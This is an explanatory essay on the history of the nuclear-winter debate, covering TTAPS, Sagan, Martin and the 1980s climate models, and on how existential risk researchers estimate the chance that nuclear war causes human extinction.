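# How Existential Risk Researchers Came to Rank Nuclear War Below Extinction Level

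## Extinction, collapse and the steps from a war to either

Scientists have warned since the 1940s that a nuclear war might end the human species. The best-known warning came in 1983, when Paul Ehrlich, Carl Sagan and eighteen colleagues wrote in *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war*, a paper in *Science*, that extinction "cannot be excluded". They worried most about smoke from burning cities, which could block sunlight and cool the planet for months or years, an effect now called nuclear winter.

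Researchers who study threats to humanity's survival have since moved far from that view. Most of their recent estimates put the chance that nuclear war wipes out humanity this century at about one in a thousand or less, and most rank artificial intelligence (AI) well above it. Some disagree with this ranking. In October 2026 a Commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* listed 17 global threats to health, and according to Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026), it named nuclear war and malicious use of AI as two that could end humanity by 2100. The summary line of Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) adds that the likelihood of both "remains low". "Low" could mean one in a thousand or one in fifty, and "end humanity" could also mean several things.

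### Terms

Extinction is the death of all humans. Forecasting studies often count a world population below 5,000 as extinction, so their extinction forecasts can include futures in which some people survive.

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. A common threshold is more than 10% within five years, which at today's population means over 800 million deaths. Other writers set it much lower, and *Extinction of the human species* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of the field, cites a proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. A war that destroyed a few very large cities would meet the lower threshold but fall far short of the higher one.

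Collapse is the loss of states, industry and large-scale trade across the world, with survivors remaining.

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects a simpler definition, which defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction, in part because humanity will inevitably die out at some point, and hardly anyone would call an ending after a billion good years an existential catastrophe. The simpler definition also leaves out disasters that people survive.

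Suppose that a war and the famine after it kill 99 percent of people. Some 80 million remain, most of them farmers in the Southern Hemisphere. They feed themselves and raise children, but their descendants never rebuild an industrial society, perhaps because the easily mined ores and fuels are gone. Such a population could last a very long time. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed to estimate that the chance of natural causes ending the species in any given year is probably less than one in 87,000. The war has therefore caused a global catastrophe and a collapse, but not extinction. Because the collapse is permanent, it is also an existential catastrophe. If the survivors had rebuilt within a thousand years, it would not have been one, despite nearly eight billion deaths,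 because the term depends on what happens to humanity's long-term future.

Not everyone distinguishes between the terms. The economist Ezra Karger helped run the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people estimated catastrophic risks. He describes extinction and catastrophe as two types of existential catastrophe in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. By the definition above, a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves the rest to recover is not existential. Neither the tournament's extinction question nor its catastrophe question isolates the case of the 80 million farmers.

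### From a war to extinction

The explosions themselves would leave most people alive. In 1983, when the arsenals were far larger than now, Sagan, in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, reported estimates of immediate deaths from several hundred million to 1.1 billion, with perhaps as many again seriously injured. That was close to half the world's population at the time, and even so a very long way from all of it. For a war to end the species, something has to reach the people whom nobody bombed. ÓhÉigeartaigh regards nuclear winter as the most credible route to a global catastrophe, and it runs through these steps:

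1. A war breaks out, of a certain size and with certain targets. The targets matter because cities hold so much that burns.
2. The fires put a large mass of soot into the stratosphere. Soot is the dark, sunlight-absorbing part of smoke, and the stratosphere is the layer of air above the weather, where rain does not wash the soot out and it can stay for years.
3. The ground cools, and harvests fail across most of the world for several years.
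4. No group of people survives anywhere.

The last step has a second branch, in which some people survive but never recover. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg include both branches in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), where they write that an extinction-level catastrophe "must kill everybody, or prevent a long-term recovery". They describe three layers of defence: preventing a disaster, responding to it before it becomes global, and being resilient enough that some people outlast it. Avoiding war belongs to the first layer. Most of the argument about nuclear extinction concerns the third, because the first two have already failed by the time soot is in the stratosphere.

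The chain omits radioactive fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer, which Sagan counted alongside smoke. It also omits indirect harm. A war could leave the survivors unable to deal with the next threat, and ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of an asteroid that a ruined world could not divert. Any chance of extinction by these routes adds to the chance from soot.

Write W for the war, S for heavy soot in the stratosphere, F for the failure of harvests and N for no survivors. The chance of extinction by this route is then a product:

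P(extinction) = P(W) × P(S | W) × P(F | W, S) × P(N | W, S, F)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(S | W) is the chance of heavy soot given that the war has happened. Each later factor is conditional on all the earlier events. Strictly, there is one such product for each kind of war, and the total is their sum.

Leaving out the "given that" can make an estimate badly wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a large war this century, and a 30% chance that such a war would fill the stratosphere with soot. The chance that a large war fills the stratosphere with soot this century is then 3%. Someone who multiplies that 3% by 10% has counted the chance of war twice, and gets a result ten times too low.

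The mistake is harder to notice further along the chain. An estimator who asks whether people in Tasmania could survive a few years without a summer may picture them with working ports, imported fertiliser and a government in Canberra. But the last factor applies after the war has already taken some of that away. If harvests have failed across the world, the war was probably also one of the worse ones, because such failures are more common after large wars and smoky fires than after small ones. However, the last factor depends on the best-placed group anywhere, not the average one. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions would best withstand global disasters, found that Australia was resilient to the widest range of them, though even Australia would need trade and cooperation.

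The following numbers are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Invented chance, given the steps above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| A large war strikes many cities this century | 10% | 10% |
| Heavy soot reaches the stratosphere | 30% | 3% |
| Harvests fail across most of the world for years | 50% | 1.5% |
| No group survives anywhere | 1% | 0.015% |

On these figures, the chance of extinction is about one in 6,700. The chance of the second branch is the same 1.5% multiplied by the 99% chance that somebody survives and an invented 5% chance that the survivors never recover. That comes to about 0.074%, five times the chance of extinction. Together, the two branches put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about one in 1,100. Two people could agree on every number in the table and still give answers that differ by a factor of six, because one was talking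 about extinction and the other about existential catastrophe.

*Defense in depth*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that when the probability of extinction is the product of the chances of getting past each layer of defense, halving any one of those chances halves the total, however large or small that chance was. A treaty that halves the chance of war therefore lowers the probability of extinction as much as a food reserve that halves the chance of no survivors, though their effects short of extinction are very different.

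Errors in the four invented numbers also multiply. If each number could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the result could lie anywhere between about one in 400 and one in 107,000, though reaching either end would take four errors in the same direction. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review requested by the US Congress, likewise describes uncertainty accumulating through all the physical and social steps from detonations to effects on society. The review included no modelling of its own and did not connect particular wars to particular outcomes.

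### Arsenals in 1983 and 2026

The size of the war that the world's arsenals allow is the easiest part of the chain to check. In 1983 Sagan counted close to 50,000 US and Soviet warheads with a combined yield near 15,000 megatons. (A megaton is the energy released by a million tonnes of TNT.) The other nuclear powers had many hundreds more warheads, which added a few hundred megatons.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives the latest world count, 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them are in military stockpiles, and the rest are retired and due to be dismantled. About 4,012 are on missiles or at bomber bases. The United States and Russia, the two countries Sagan counted, own almost 86% of the total, or roughly 10,500 warheads, which is about a fifth of what they had at the time of his count.

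Explosive yield has fallen further. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) puts the combined yield of usable warheads at more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs. That is about 1,600 megatons at 12 kilotons per bomb, Sagan's figure for Hiroshima, or about 2,000 at the 15 kilotons more commonly used today. Both totals are roughly an eighth of the 1983 figure, though Sagan's total covered two countries' entire arsenals and the new one covers only usable weapons, worldwide.

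The baseline case in Sagan's article was a war of 5,000 megatons and 10,400 explosions. No one could fight that war today, because it needs more warheads than all nine nuclear-armed states have available and more than twice their combined yield. The National Academies' committee proposes 2,000 warheads as the size of a large war between major powers. It also considers a country more likely to use around half its arsenal than to use all of it, which some earlier studies had assumed.

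The danger may not have fallen as much as the arsenal, which is now one-fifth the size. Sagan's smallest case was a war of 100 megatons, less than 1% of the strategic arsenals of the time, with every bomb aimed at a city centre. His team's model still produced a severe cooling, because the cooling depended on smoke rather than total explosive power. Such a war would use about a tenth of today's usable warheads. If the 1983 smoke estimates were right, disarmament has ruled out the largest wars, but the remaining weapons could still cause a severe cooling.

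The number of nuclear warheads available for use has risen every year since 2017, when it reached a low of 9,272, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. The world total still falls each year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

### Who the researchers are

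In 1983 one group of scientists studied most of the steps from a nuclear war to extinction. Sagan co-wrote both the climate study that predicted the cold and the biological paper that raised the possibility of extinction. The work has since divided between two groups that do not always read each other's research closely.

Climate scientists who study nuclear winter work on the middle steps between a war and extinction or collapse. They put an assumed mass of soot into a computer model of the atmosphere and report the resulting light, temperature and rainfall. Some work with crop and food specialists to estimate the lost harvests and deaths that would follow. They seldom estimate the probability of the war, and usually don't address whether anyone would survive.

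Existential risk researchers start from that question. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* describes their field as emerging and interdisciplinary. The field treats asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI as one class of problem, so its researchers compare risks that specialists study separately. Many are philosophers or economists. Their best-known institutes have been the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Much of the field's money has come from a few donors. The *Author Correction* (2019) to the paper on natural extinction by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall lists as funders Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, along with the European Research Council. Toby Ord also wrote *The Precipice* (2020), which contains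 the ranking of risks that other researchers cite most often.

Much of the argument takes place outside journals, on the Effective Altruism Forum and similar sites, where amateurs and professionals rework each other's numbers. Grilo (2024) re-examined the XPT data in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* and found that 10 of 161 forecasters had put the chance of extinction by nuclear war before 2100 at exactly zero. For that chance to be zero, at least one of the probabilities multiplied to get it must be zero, and it is hard to see which one anyone could be that sure of.

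The XPT brought in people from outside the field, including superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The field itself is a small number of people who share funders, institutes and reading lists, so ten similar estimates from them are probably much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Existential risk researchers mostly take the soot and famine figures from climate scientists, but they estimate the chances of war, survival and recovery themselves, with little data. ÓhÉigeartaigh, one of these researchers, writes that with no comparable extinctions to learn from, researchers "must fumble in the dark with what we have".

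## The claim of 1983 that extinction could not be excluded

### Fallout and ozone

Until 1982, anyone arguing that a nuclear war could kill everyone relied mainly on radioactive fallout or damage to the ozone layer. Fallout had worried the public since the 1950s, when hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive debris around the world. The ozone argument became public only in 1974. The heat of a nuclear fireball turns some of the nitrogen in the air into nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone, the gas that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

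The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to study all the worldwide effects of a large nuclear war. Earlier studies had looked mostly at fallout, according to the agency's own account, *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*. The Academy reported in 1975, and many people learned of its figures from the journalist Jonathan Schell's book *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which began as articles in *The New Yorker*. Schell wrote that after a 10,000-megaton war the Academy expected long-range fallout to give each person in the Northern Hemisphere about four rems of radiation over 20 to 30 years, and each person in the Southern Hemisphere a third of that. A dose likely to kill a healthy adult is about a hundred times the northern dose. The Academy expected cancer deaths to rise by about 2%.

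Its ozone figures were far worse. The Northern Hemisphere might lose up to 70% of its ozone, and anyone outdoors could then get an incapacitating sunburn in ten minutes. The climate effects looked less serious. Schell gives an expected cooling of about one degree Fahrenheit from ozone loss and another degree from dust and smoke.

Schell complained that American and Soviet leaders spoke of the ruin of the warring nations, the end of civilisation and the end of the species as if they were the same thing. His case for extinction depended heavily on damage from ultraviolet light. Animals and insects would go blind, plants would lose their pollinators, and the single-celled organisms that feed the rest of the ocean would die. One alga escapes bright sun by diving, and in experiments a 16% loss of ozone was enough to kill it before it got deep enough. Few of the other steps in his argument had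 even that much evidence, as Schell said repeatedly, and he did not claim that extinction was certain. *The fate of extinction arguments* (Martin, 1983) summarises his book as arguing that there was a good chance of extinction, and that it would be immeasurably worse than any massacre that left survivors.

Brian Martin, who worked in the mathematics department of the Australian National University, supported the peace movement but thought it was misleading itself. In *Critique of nuclear extinction*, Martin (1982) estimated that a global war would kill 400 to 450 million people directly, and that famine and epidemics might kill several hundred million more. Some four billion people, about nine-tenths of the world's population, would survive. He argued that most of the radioactivity would decay before it travelled far from the targets, and that ozone loss would cause skin cancer and perhaps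 harm crops but was very unlikely to kill people on a large scale.

He also looked for serious arguments that nuclear war could kill everyone and found only two. One, about genetic damage from radioactive strontium, had almost no support among scientists. The other held only if there were at least ten times as many warheads as existed. The popular idea of "overkill", he argued, came from bad arithmetic. It assumed that because the Hiroshima bomb killed roughly ten people per tonne of explosive power, a 6,500-megaton war would kill 65 billion, more than twelve times the world's population. But a bomb a thousand times as powerful could not have killed a thousand times as many people at Hiroshima, because the city had only about 250,000.

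### How smoke entered the argument

The ozone argument lost much of its force in the same year, and the person responsible was one of the scientists who had first shown how nitrogen oxides control ozone. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, tells the story. *Ambio*, a Swedish environmental journal, was preparing a special issue on nuclear war and asked the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen to cover the atmosphere. Crutzen and his colleague John Birks ran their ozone model on the journal's war scenario and found no large loss. The superpowers had been replacing multi-megaton bombs with larger numbers of smaller warheads, whose fireballs don't carry much nitrogen oxide far up into the stratosphere. (More recent models find a different threat to ozone, from soot heating the stratosphere.)

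While working on the problem, Crutzen and Birks happened to think about the smoke from the fires. Quick calculations suggested that it could absorb a large fraction of the sunlight, and they added this to their paper, which carried the subtitle "twilight at noon". They were concerned with the effects of darkness on harvests and sea life, and with severe smog across the Northern Hemisphere. By December 1982, Martin was telling Australian readers in *The global health effects of nuclear war* that smoke might cut sunlight in the middle northern latitudes by 90% or more for a few months.

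In his critique of the extinction claim, Martin had already accepted that smoke from a war in spring or summer might lead to widespread starvation. But he expected any change in climate to take years or decades, slowly enough for most people to live through it, and did not foresee sudden cold. He also thought a northern war would leave places such as South America, Africa, India and Australasia relatively unscathed. His estimate of four billion survivors was therefore open to challenge once somebody worked out how the smoke would affect temperature.

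### The TTAPS calculation

Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) did that in *Nuclear winter*, a study usually called TTAPS after the initials of Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan. The five had worked on volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and dust storms on Mars, and they used models they had built for volcanic dust. They were already reassessing the Academy's 1975 findings when they heard about the smoke.

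The team ran the calculation for several dozen hypothetical wars. Sagan describes five of them in his *Foreign Affairs* essay, and four are below.

| War | Yield (megatons) | Explosions | What goes into the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: cities and military targets | 5,000 | 10,400 | Smoke from cities and suburbs, and dust |
| Military targets only | 3,000 | 2,250 | Dust only, with no fires at all |
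| City centres only | 100 | 1,000 | Smoke only, from 100 large cities |
| "Severe" war on cities and military targets | 10,000 | 16,160 | Smoke, and six times as much fine dust per megaton as in the 3,000-megaton case |

The next step was to estimate how much smoke and dust each war would produce. The mass of smoke from a city is the area burned, times the material burned per unit of area, times the share of that material that rises as smoke. In the baseline war, 12,000 square kilometres of inner city burned, at 10 grams per square centimetre, and 1.1% rose as smoke. That gives about 13 million tonnes, or 13 teragrams (Tg), the unit climate scientists use. Another 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs burned at 1.5 grams per square centimetre, with 3.6% rising as smoke, which gives about 124 Tg. On these assumptions, about nine-tenths of the urban smoke came from suburbs. Dust came from explosions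 at ground level, which vaporise and pulverise the surface.

A second model simulated how the particles clumped together, sank and washed out in rain. The last model calculated how much sunlight reached each height and how heat moved up and down through the air. Smoke absorbs visible sunlight but lets through much of the infrared heat leaving the ground, so the air around the smoke warms while the ground cools.

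The team ran these calculations for a single vertical column of air that represented the whole Northern Hemisphere. They assumed that smoke and dust were spread evenly across the hemisphere from the start. In many of the simulated wars of several thousand megatons, light at the ground fell to a few percent of normal and land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C, according to the abstract of *Nuclear winter*, which also calls the results "necessarily imprecise". In the baseline war, the temperature fell to about −23 °C. Even the 3,000-megaton war, in which, as Sagan put it, not a blade of grass burned, cooled the land about as much as an ice age, though for months or years rather than millennia.

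The team's most surprising result was that a 100-megaton war was enough to bring months of frost in a northern summer. But this case also assumed that 3.3% of the burned material rose as smoke, three times the share for inner cities in the baseline. Sagan put the threshold for severe climatic change at about 100 Tg of smoke. Even at the higher rate, producing that much would take about 30,000 square kilometres of burning inner city, two and a half times the inner-city area in the baseline war.

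Martin objected that people would take the 100-megaton case to show that any war of that size could cause a nuclear winter, when a militarily realistic 100-megaton attack would burn relatively few cities. Norman Myers, who co-wrote the companion paper on biology, came close to this reading in "The Long-term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War" (*Environmental Conservation*, 1984), where he put the critical threshold as low as 100 megatons and pointed out that Britain's arsenal alone was much larger. His warning makes sense only if Britain used most of its arsenal on city centres.

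### What one column of air leaves out

The first omission is the ocean's effect on temperature. Water holds so much heat that the sea would cool by a few degrees at most, and winds off it would keep coasts milder than continental interiors. The team said in the text of its paper that the published temperatures were for land far from the sea, but Martin found that most readers had taken the figures from the tables and the abstract, where the extreme land results stood out.

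A single-column model also has no horizontal winds. Real winds would thin the smoke over the countries at war, carrying some of it to the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere and some to places where it would wash out sooner. Sagan cited a preliminary estimate that winds would reduce the northern cooling by about 30%, for example from 40 degrees Celsius to 30. He left this correction out of the rest of his essay as "a small margin of safety". He also left out two effects in the other direction. Smoke in the dry upper air might avoid being rained out for longer than in the model, and hot smoke above cold ground would make the air more stable, which would slow the fall of the particles.

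The model also had no seasons. It used annual averages of sunlight and temperature, so a war in January had the same result as a war in July. The timing matters enormously to farmers, because frost destroys a crop in July but mostly does not in January.

Sagan acknowledged most of these limits and called for a three-dimensional calculation. Beginning in 1984, three-dimensional models predicted considerably milder cooling. The limits did not affect the basic finding that smoke from burning cities would cool the ground, but they did affect estimates of how cold it would get and how far the cold would spread, and the argument for extinction depended on both.

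### From cold to extinction

In April 1983, months before either paper appeared, about 100 scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some reviewed the climate results, and a group of 40 biologists considered what those results would mean for living things. The biology paper by Ehrlich and his co-authors came out of that meeting.

The biologists used the 10,000-megaton "severe" case rather than the baseline war. It assumed about twice the baseline's yield and less favourable values for the uncertain quantities. Martin learned part of the reason from Michael MacCracken, an atmospheric scientist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. The TTAPS team's draft had used a 10,000-megaton war as its baseline. After comments from reviewers, the team corrected a factor-of-two error in the smoke density and also halved the war to 5,000 megatons, and the two changes cancelled out. The biologists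 kept the larger war, which they regarded as a maximum but plausible case.

Their argument, as Sagan relays it, starts with food. A cooling of 12 to 15 °C would wipe out wheat and maize in the United States, even if every farm and road still worked. Cities hold about a week's food, and people could not reach the larger grain stores once transport broke down. As farming failed, survivors would turn to wild plants and animals, which would also be dying. Tropical species tolerate cold poorly. Darkness would kill the plankton in the sea, and the fish would starve. Radiation would weaken people's resistance to disease, and once the smoke cleared, sunlight would contain far more ultraviolet than before.

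*Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war* concluded from this that there might eventually be no human survivors in the Northern Hemisphere. The claim about the whole species also depended on the cold and darkness crossing the equator, which the abstract says only "now seems possible". The paper judged that almost any realistic war between the superpowers was likely to bring changes large enough to cause an extinction event at least as severe as the one that ended the dinosaurs. In that event, it said, the extinction of *Homo sapiens* could not be excluded.

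Some of the premises rested on measurement. Researchers knew roughly how much cold kills a crop, how little light a plant can live on and what dose of radiation kills a person. They also had the example of Tambora, whose eruption in 1815 cooled the world by only about 1 °C but led to the hard frosts of the following year, "the year without a summer" in Europe and America. The northern temperatures, however, came from a model. Martin points out that the biologists then applied the model's figures for land to the whole globe, including the oceans, a step that neither the model nor any measurement supported.

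The rest was judgment, because Sagan admitted that there was no experimental information, "even for aquaria or terraria", on what cold, darkness, radiation, toxic smoke and ultraviolet light would do together. He feared that the combined harm would be much greater than the sum of the separate harms. He may have been right, but this justified wide uncertainty rather than a firm conclusion. The comparison with the dinosaurs is also weaker than it looks, because an event that kills most species does not necessarily kill humans, who can store food, make clothes and light fires.

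Martin's main complaint was that the paper never explained precisely how everyone would die. By his account, it mentioned human extinction only in its summary and conclusion. The paper listed things that would make a famine worse but not those that would ease it. Rich countries could stretch their reserves a long way by eating grain instead of feeding it to livestock, and poor countries could grow food on land used for export crops. The paper also did not look for places where people might survive. Martin suggested Tasmania, an island far from the war with plenty of hydroelectric power and enough sheep to help a small population through a failed harvest. To show that the species would die out, the paper needed to explain why nobody would survive there or in any similar place.

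They could say that extinction "cannot be excluded" without showing that, and they gave no probability. The phrase would fit a chance of one in five or one in a million. Read literally, the claim contradicts almost none of the later estimates that seem to reject it. In the XPT, it conflicts only with the answers of the ten forecasters who gave zero. It still influenced readers, because twenty well-known scientists would hardly have published such a sentence about a chance they thought negligible. The abstract calls the conclusions the consensus of the meeting, so the wording may also have been what a large group could agree on, though this is a guess.

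Martin offers another explanation of the wording. "Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War" argued that decision-makers ought to know about the scenarios most likely to cause long-term effects, so it had to show only that the worst was possible. Much of the dispute that followed arose because its critics were asking a different question, namely what was most likely to happen.

### Sagan's argument in *Foreign Affairs*

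At the start of his essay, Sagan wrote that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence than do assertions on other matters" because more is at stake. But later he wrote that although nobody could know that the worst would happen, the matter was so grave that it was wise to contemplate it, "especially when its probability is not extremely small".

Both principles are reasonable, but the first is about when to believe a prediction and the second is about when to take precautions against what it predicts, so someone can think extinction unlikely and still want to cut arsenals. But Sagan attached a condition to the second principle that can't be met without at least a rough probability, and neither he nor the biologists supplied one. He came closest when he observed that the effects overlooked by earlier studies of nuclear war had almost always made the expected consequences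 worse.

He then explained why extinction mattered so much more to him than the deaths of several hundred million people. He assumed that the population would stay the same size, that people would live for about 100 years, and that the species would last another ten million years, a typical span for a successful species. That is 100,000 lifetimes, so with about five billion people alive at any time, 500 trillion people would be yet to be born. Extinction would prevent a million times as many lives as a war that killed 500 million people would end.

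Sagan put a number on the difference that Schell had called immeasurable. If one accepts his figures and counts people who never come to exist as a loss, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is as bad in expectation as the certain death of 500 million people. The same reasoning later became central to existential risk research. Because it makes even very small probabilities important, it also matters whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million, and "cannot be excluded" is compatible with either.

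Sagan based his policy argument on his view that smoke and dust would have only minor effects up to a threshold, beyond which the climate would deteriorate quickly. He placed the threshold very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads, with fewer needed in attacks on cities and more in attacks on missile silos. He wanted to cut the world's arsenals by more than 90%, to below the threshold, so that no accident or act of madness could cause a nuclear winter. He also argued that a large first strike would be suicidal even without retaliation, because the cold would reach the attacker within days or weeks.

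Martin noted that a sharp threshold was convenient for someone who wanted to set a disarmament target, and later researchers qualified the idea or dropped it. The TTAPS scenarios may have made the threshold look sharper than it was. Most of them produced similar amounts of soot despite very different yields, so the outcome seemed to depend little on the kind of war. Today's military stockpiles are still almost five times the upper end of Sagan's target range.

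### The launch

The public heard about all this before either scientific paper appeared. On 30 October 1983, *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with a circulation of about 30 million, published Sagan's *Nuclear Winter* (1983). Sagan made a version of Martin's point about overkill, noting that the world's arsenals equalled about a million Hiroshima bombs but that there were fewer than 3,000 cities with 100,000 people or more. Martin had used the mismatch to show that the bombs could not kill everyone, whereas Sagan used it to show that the superpowers had far more weapons than they needed to deter each other.

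A two-day conference opened in a Washington hotel the next day. Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* quotes Sagan telling the audience in his opening that it was Halloween and that he wished he had only a ghost story to tell. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who attended, recalled very few empty chairs and many television cameras in *'The Dark Nuclear Winter'*. The main event was a 90-minute television link with scientists in Moscow, who said their own research had led to very similar conclusions. *Science* published the two papers on 23 December, almost eight weeks later.

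By then scientists had examined the work more closely than this order of events suggests. The team had circulated a draft in the spring, scientists at the Cambridge meeting had spent days on it, and reviewers had caught at least one substantial error. But for those eight weeks, outsiders had no published papers to check the claims against.

The organisers had ruled that the conference would discuss science and not policy, but the rule was hard to keep. When Nader asked whether a successful first strike would amount to suicide, Sagan called this a policy question, but then answered that if "Nation A" made such an attack on "Nation B", it would indeed have killed itself. Myers thought that the scientists had been "invariably scrupulous to remain objective". Martin did not think that science and policy could be kept apart, because the choice of which facts to present already pointed towards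 a policy. He estimated that the campaign had spent at least many tens of thousands of dollars on public relations.

The 1983 claim reached a very large audience. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) counted scores of newspaper reports, magazine articles and television segments. Many biologists found the case compelling. *Could wildlife survive a nuclear winter*, a note in a conservation journal, told readers they could no longer stay out of the nuclear debate. Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) says the dispute that followed was fierce and lasted for the rest of the decade.

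The harshest criticism came from Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs. In *The National Interest* and then *The Wall Street Journal*, he called the study "worst-case analysis run amok" and said that its authors had sidestepped peer review. The TTAPS team denied this and questioned whether Seitz was a scientist. Seitz had also collected harsh remarks from famous physicists, and Martin wrote to the physicists to ask whether the quotations were accurate.

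Jonathan Katz stood by his description of nuclear winter as humbug. Freeman Dyson, whom Seitz had quoted as calling the study "an absolutely atrocious piece of science", did not believe he had said it but could not prove that he hadn't. Richard Feynman could not remember. According to Seitz, Victor Weisskopf had said that the science was terrible but that perhaps the psychology was good. Weisskopf replied that he might have called the science "unreliable", and that he still thought so, because nuclear winter was plausible but not yet proved.

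## How three-dimensional models weakened the claim between 1984 and 1991

### Oceans, winds and seasons

The climate models that followed TTAPS divided the atmosphere into a layered grid of boxes and calculated how heat, air and moisture moved between neighbouring boxes. Climate scientists already used such models for other purposes. Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, added smoke to one of them and published the results in *Nature* in 1984. According to *nuclear winter*, an online review of the physics, they put 200 Tg of smoke between 1 and 10 kilometres above the ground, close to the 225 Tg in the TTAPS baseline, counting fires outside cities. Their grid was coarse, with six layers and boxes roughly 500 kilometres across.

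In the first three-dimensional calculations, land cooled by about 20 °C, but coasts stayed much warmer than the interiors of continents. A winter war had far less effect than a summer one, because there is little sunlight for smoke to block during a northern winter.

A Soviet team had got there first. Vladimir Alexandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' computing centre, published a three-dimensional simulation in December 1983, the same month as TTAPS. Turco called the Soviet work primitive, and Thompson said that it used an obsolete American climate model. Both later took this back and said that the Soviet model had the same weaknesses as all the others. (Alexandrov disappeared in 1985, in circumstances that remain unexplained.)

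Scientists disagreed about how far the predictions of cooling had fallen. Lynn Anspaugh, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, plotted them in order of completion. In *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War* (1986), he concluded that they had become less extreme as the models improved. His graph began with the 35 °C drop predicted by TTAPS. Sagan objected that, according to the TTAPS paper, the ocean would reduce the cooling of continental interiors by about 30%. That gives a drop of about 25 °C, which he thought later models had essentially confirmed. Anspaugh replied that the paper's main graph showed 35 °C without this caveat, and that the biology paper Sagan co-wrote had used figures of 40 °C and more. The second point is weaker, because the biology paper assumed a war twice as large.

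Turco agreed with Sagan. In *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (1986), he reported that new models still produced temperature drops of up to 35 °C within a week in the summer half of the year. After allowing for the oceans and the season, he found the old and new predictions very similar.

Both sides had a case, because the number most readers took from the 1983 paper had shrunk by a third or more, while the corrected number in its text had barely changed. But the argument for extinction depended less on the average than on where and when it would be cold. TTAPS had described a freeze across a whole hemisphere at any time of year. The new models showed severe cold inland after a spring or summer war, and much less on coasts or in winter. That left many more places where people might survive.

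### How much smoke, and for how long

A 1985 review by the US National Research Council found that nuclear winter was a "clear possibility" (quoted in Sagan 1986, *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*). The Council thought the effects were about as likely to be worse than its baseline case as to be milder. It estimated that a major war would produce between about 20 and 640 Tg of smoke.

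The applied mathematician George Carrier, who chaired the review, estimated how wrong each input might be. He allowed a factor of two for the amount of fuel, two for the share that would burn, three for the share of burned fuel that would become smoke, and three for the smoke that rain would remove early on. Anspaugh combined these by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about five, though he said it was not obvious how to combine them. Because the errors multiply, they are better combined on a logarithmic scale, which gives about six. If all four errors went the same way, the estimate would be off by a factor of 36.

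Such errors could determine whether there was a nuclear winter at all. Michael MacCracken at Livermore had varied the amount of smoke in his model and calculated the cooling ten days later across most of the Northern Hemisphere. Most studies assumed 120 to 140 Tg of smoke, and in that range the cooling changed steeply with the amount. With a half or a third as much smoke, nearly all the cooling disappeared. One of his colleagues had just added up the burnable material in the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries and found a third or less of what other studies had assumed. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), a paper in *Nature*, concluded that published estimates allowed for either massive or comparatively minor effects on the climate.

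The first three-dimensional models had mostly kept the smoke where the modellers put it, but Robert Malone and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory let it move. In their model, sunlight heated the smoke, which warmed the air around it, and the rising air carried the smoke into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. This self-lofting could keep smoke in the air for months instead of days, and would speed its spread into the Southern Hemisphere. Estimates of how long some cooling would last therefore grew, even as estimates of the cold in the first weeks generally became milder.

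### From freezing to famine

The largest study of the decade came from the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), part of an international federation of scientific academies and unions. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries worked on it, and its two volumes are dated 1985 and 1986. The scientists tried to describe a middle case and considered a war of about 6,000 megatons and 12,000 warheads.

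The first volume, whose summary Turco reprinted, assumed that early rain would remove 30 to 50% of the smoke. That left 50 to 150 Tg in the air, including about 30 Tg of soot. After a summer war, land under dense patches of smoke would be 20 to 40 °C colder within days. Average summer temperatures in the northern mid-latitudes would fall to those of autumn or early winter for weeks or longer. After a winter war, many areas might have only an unusually hard winter. Smoke that reached a stable layer high in the atmosphere could cool the world by several degrees for months to years.

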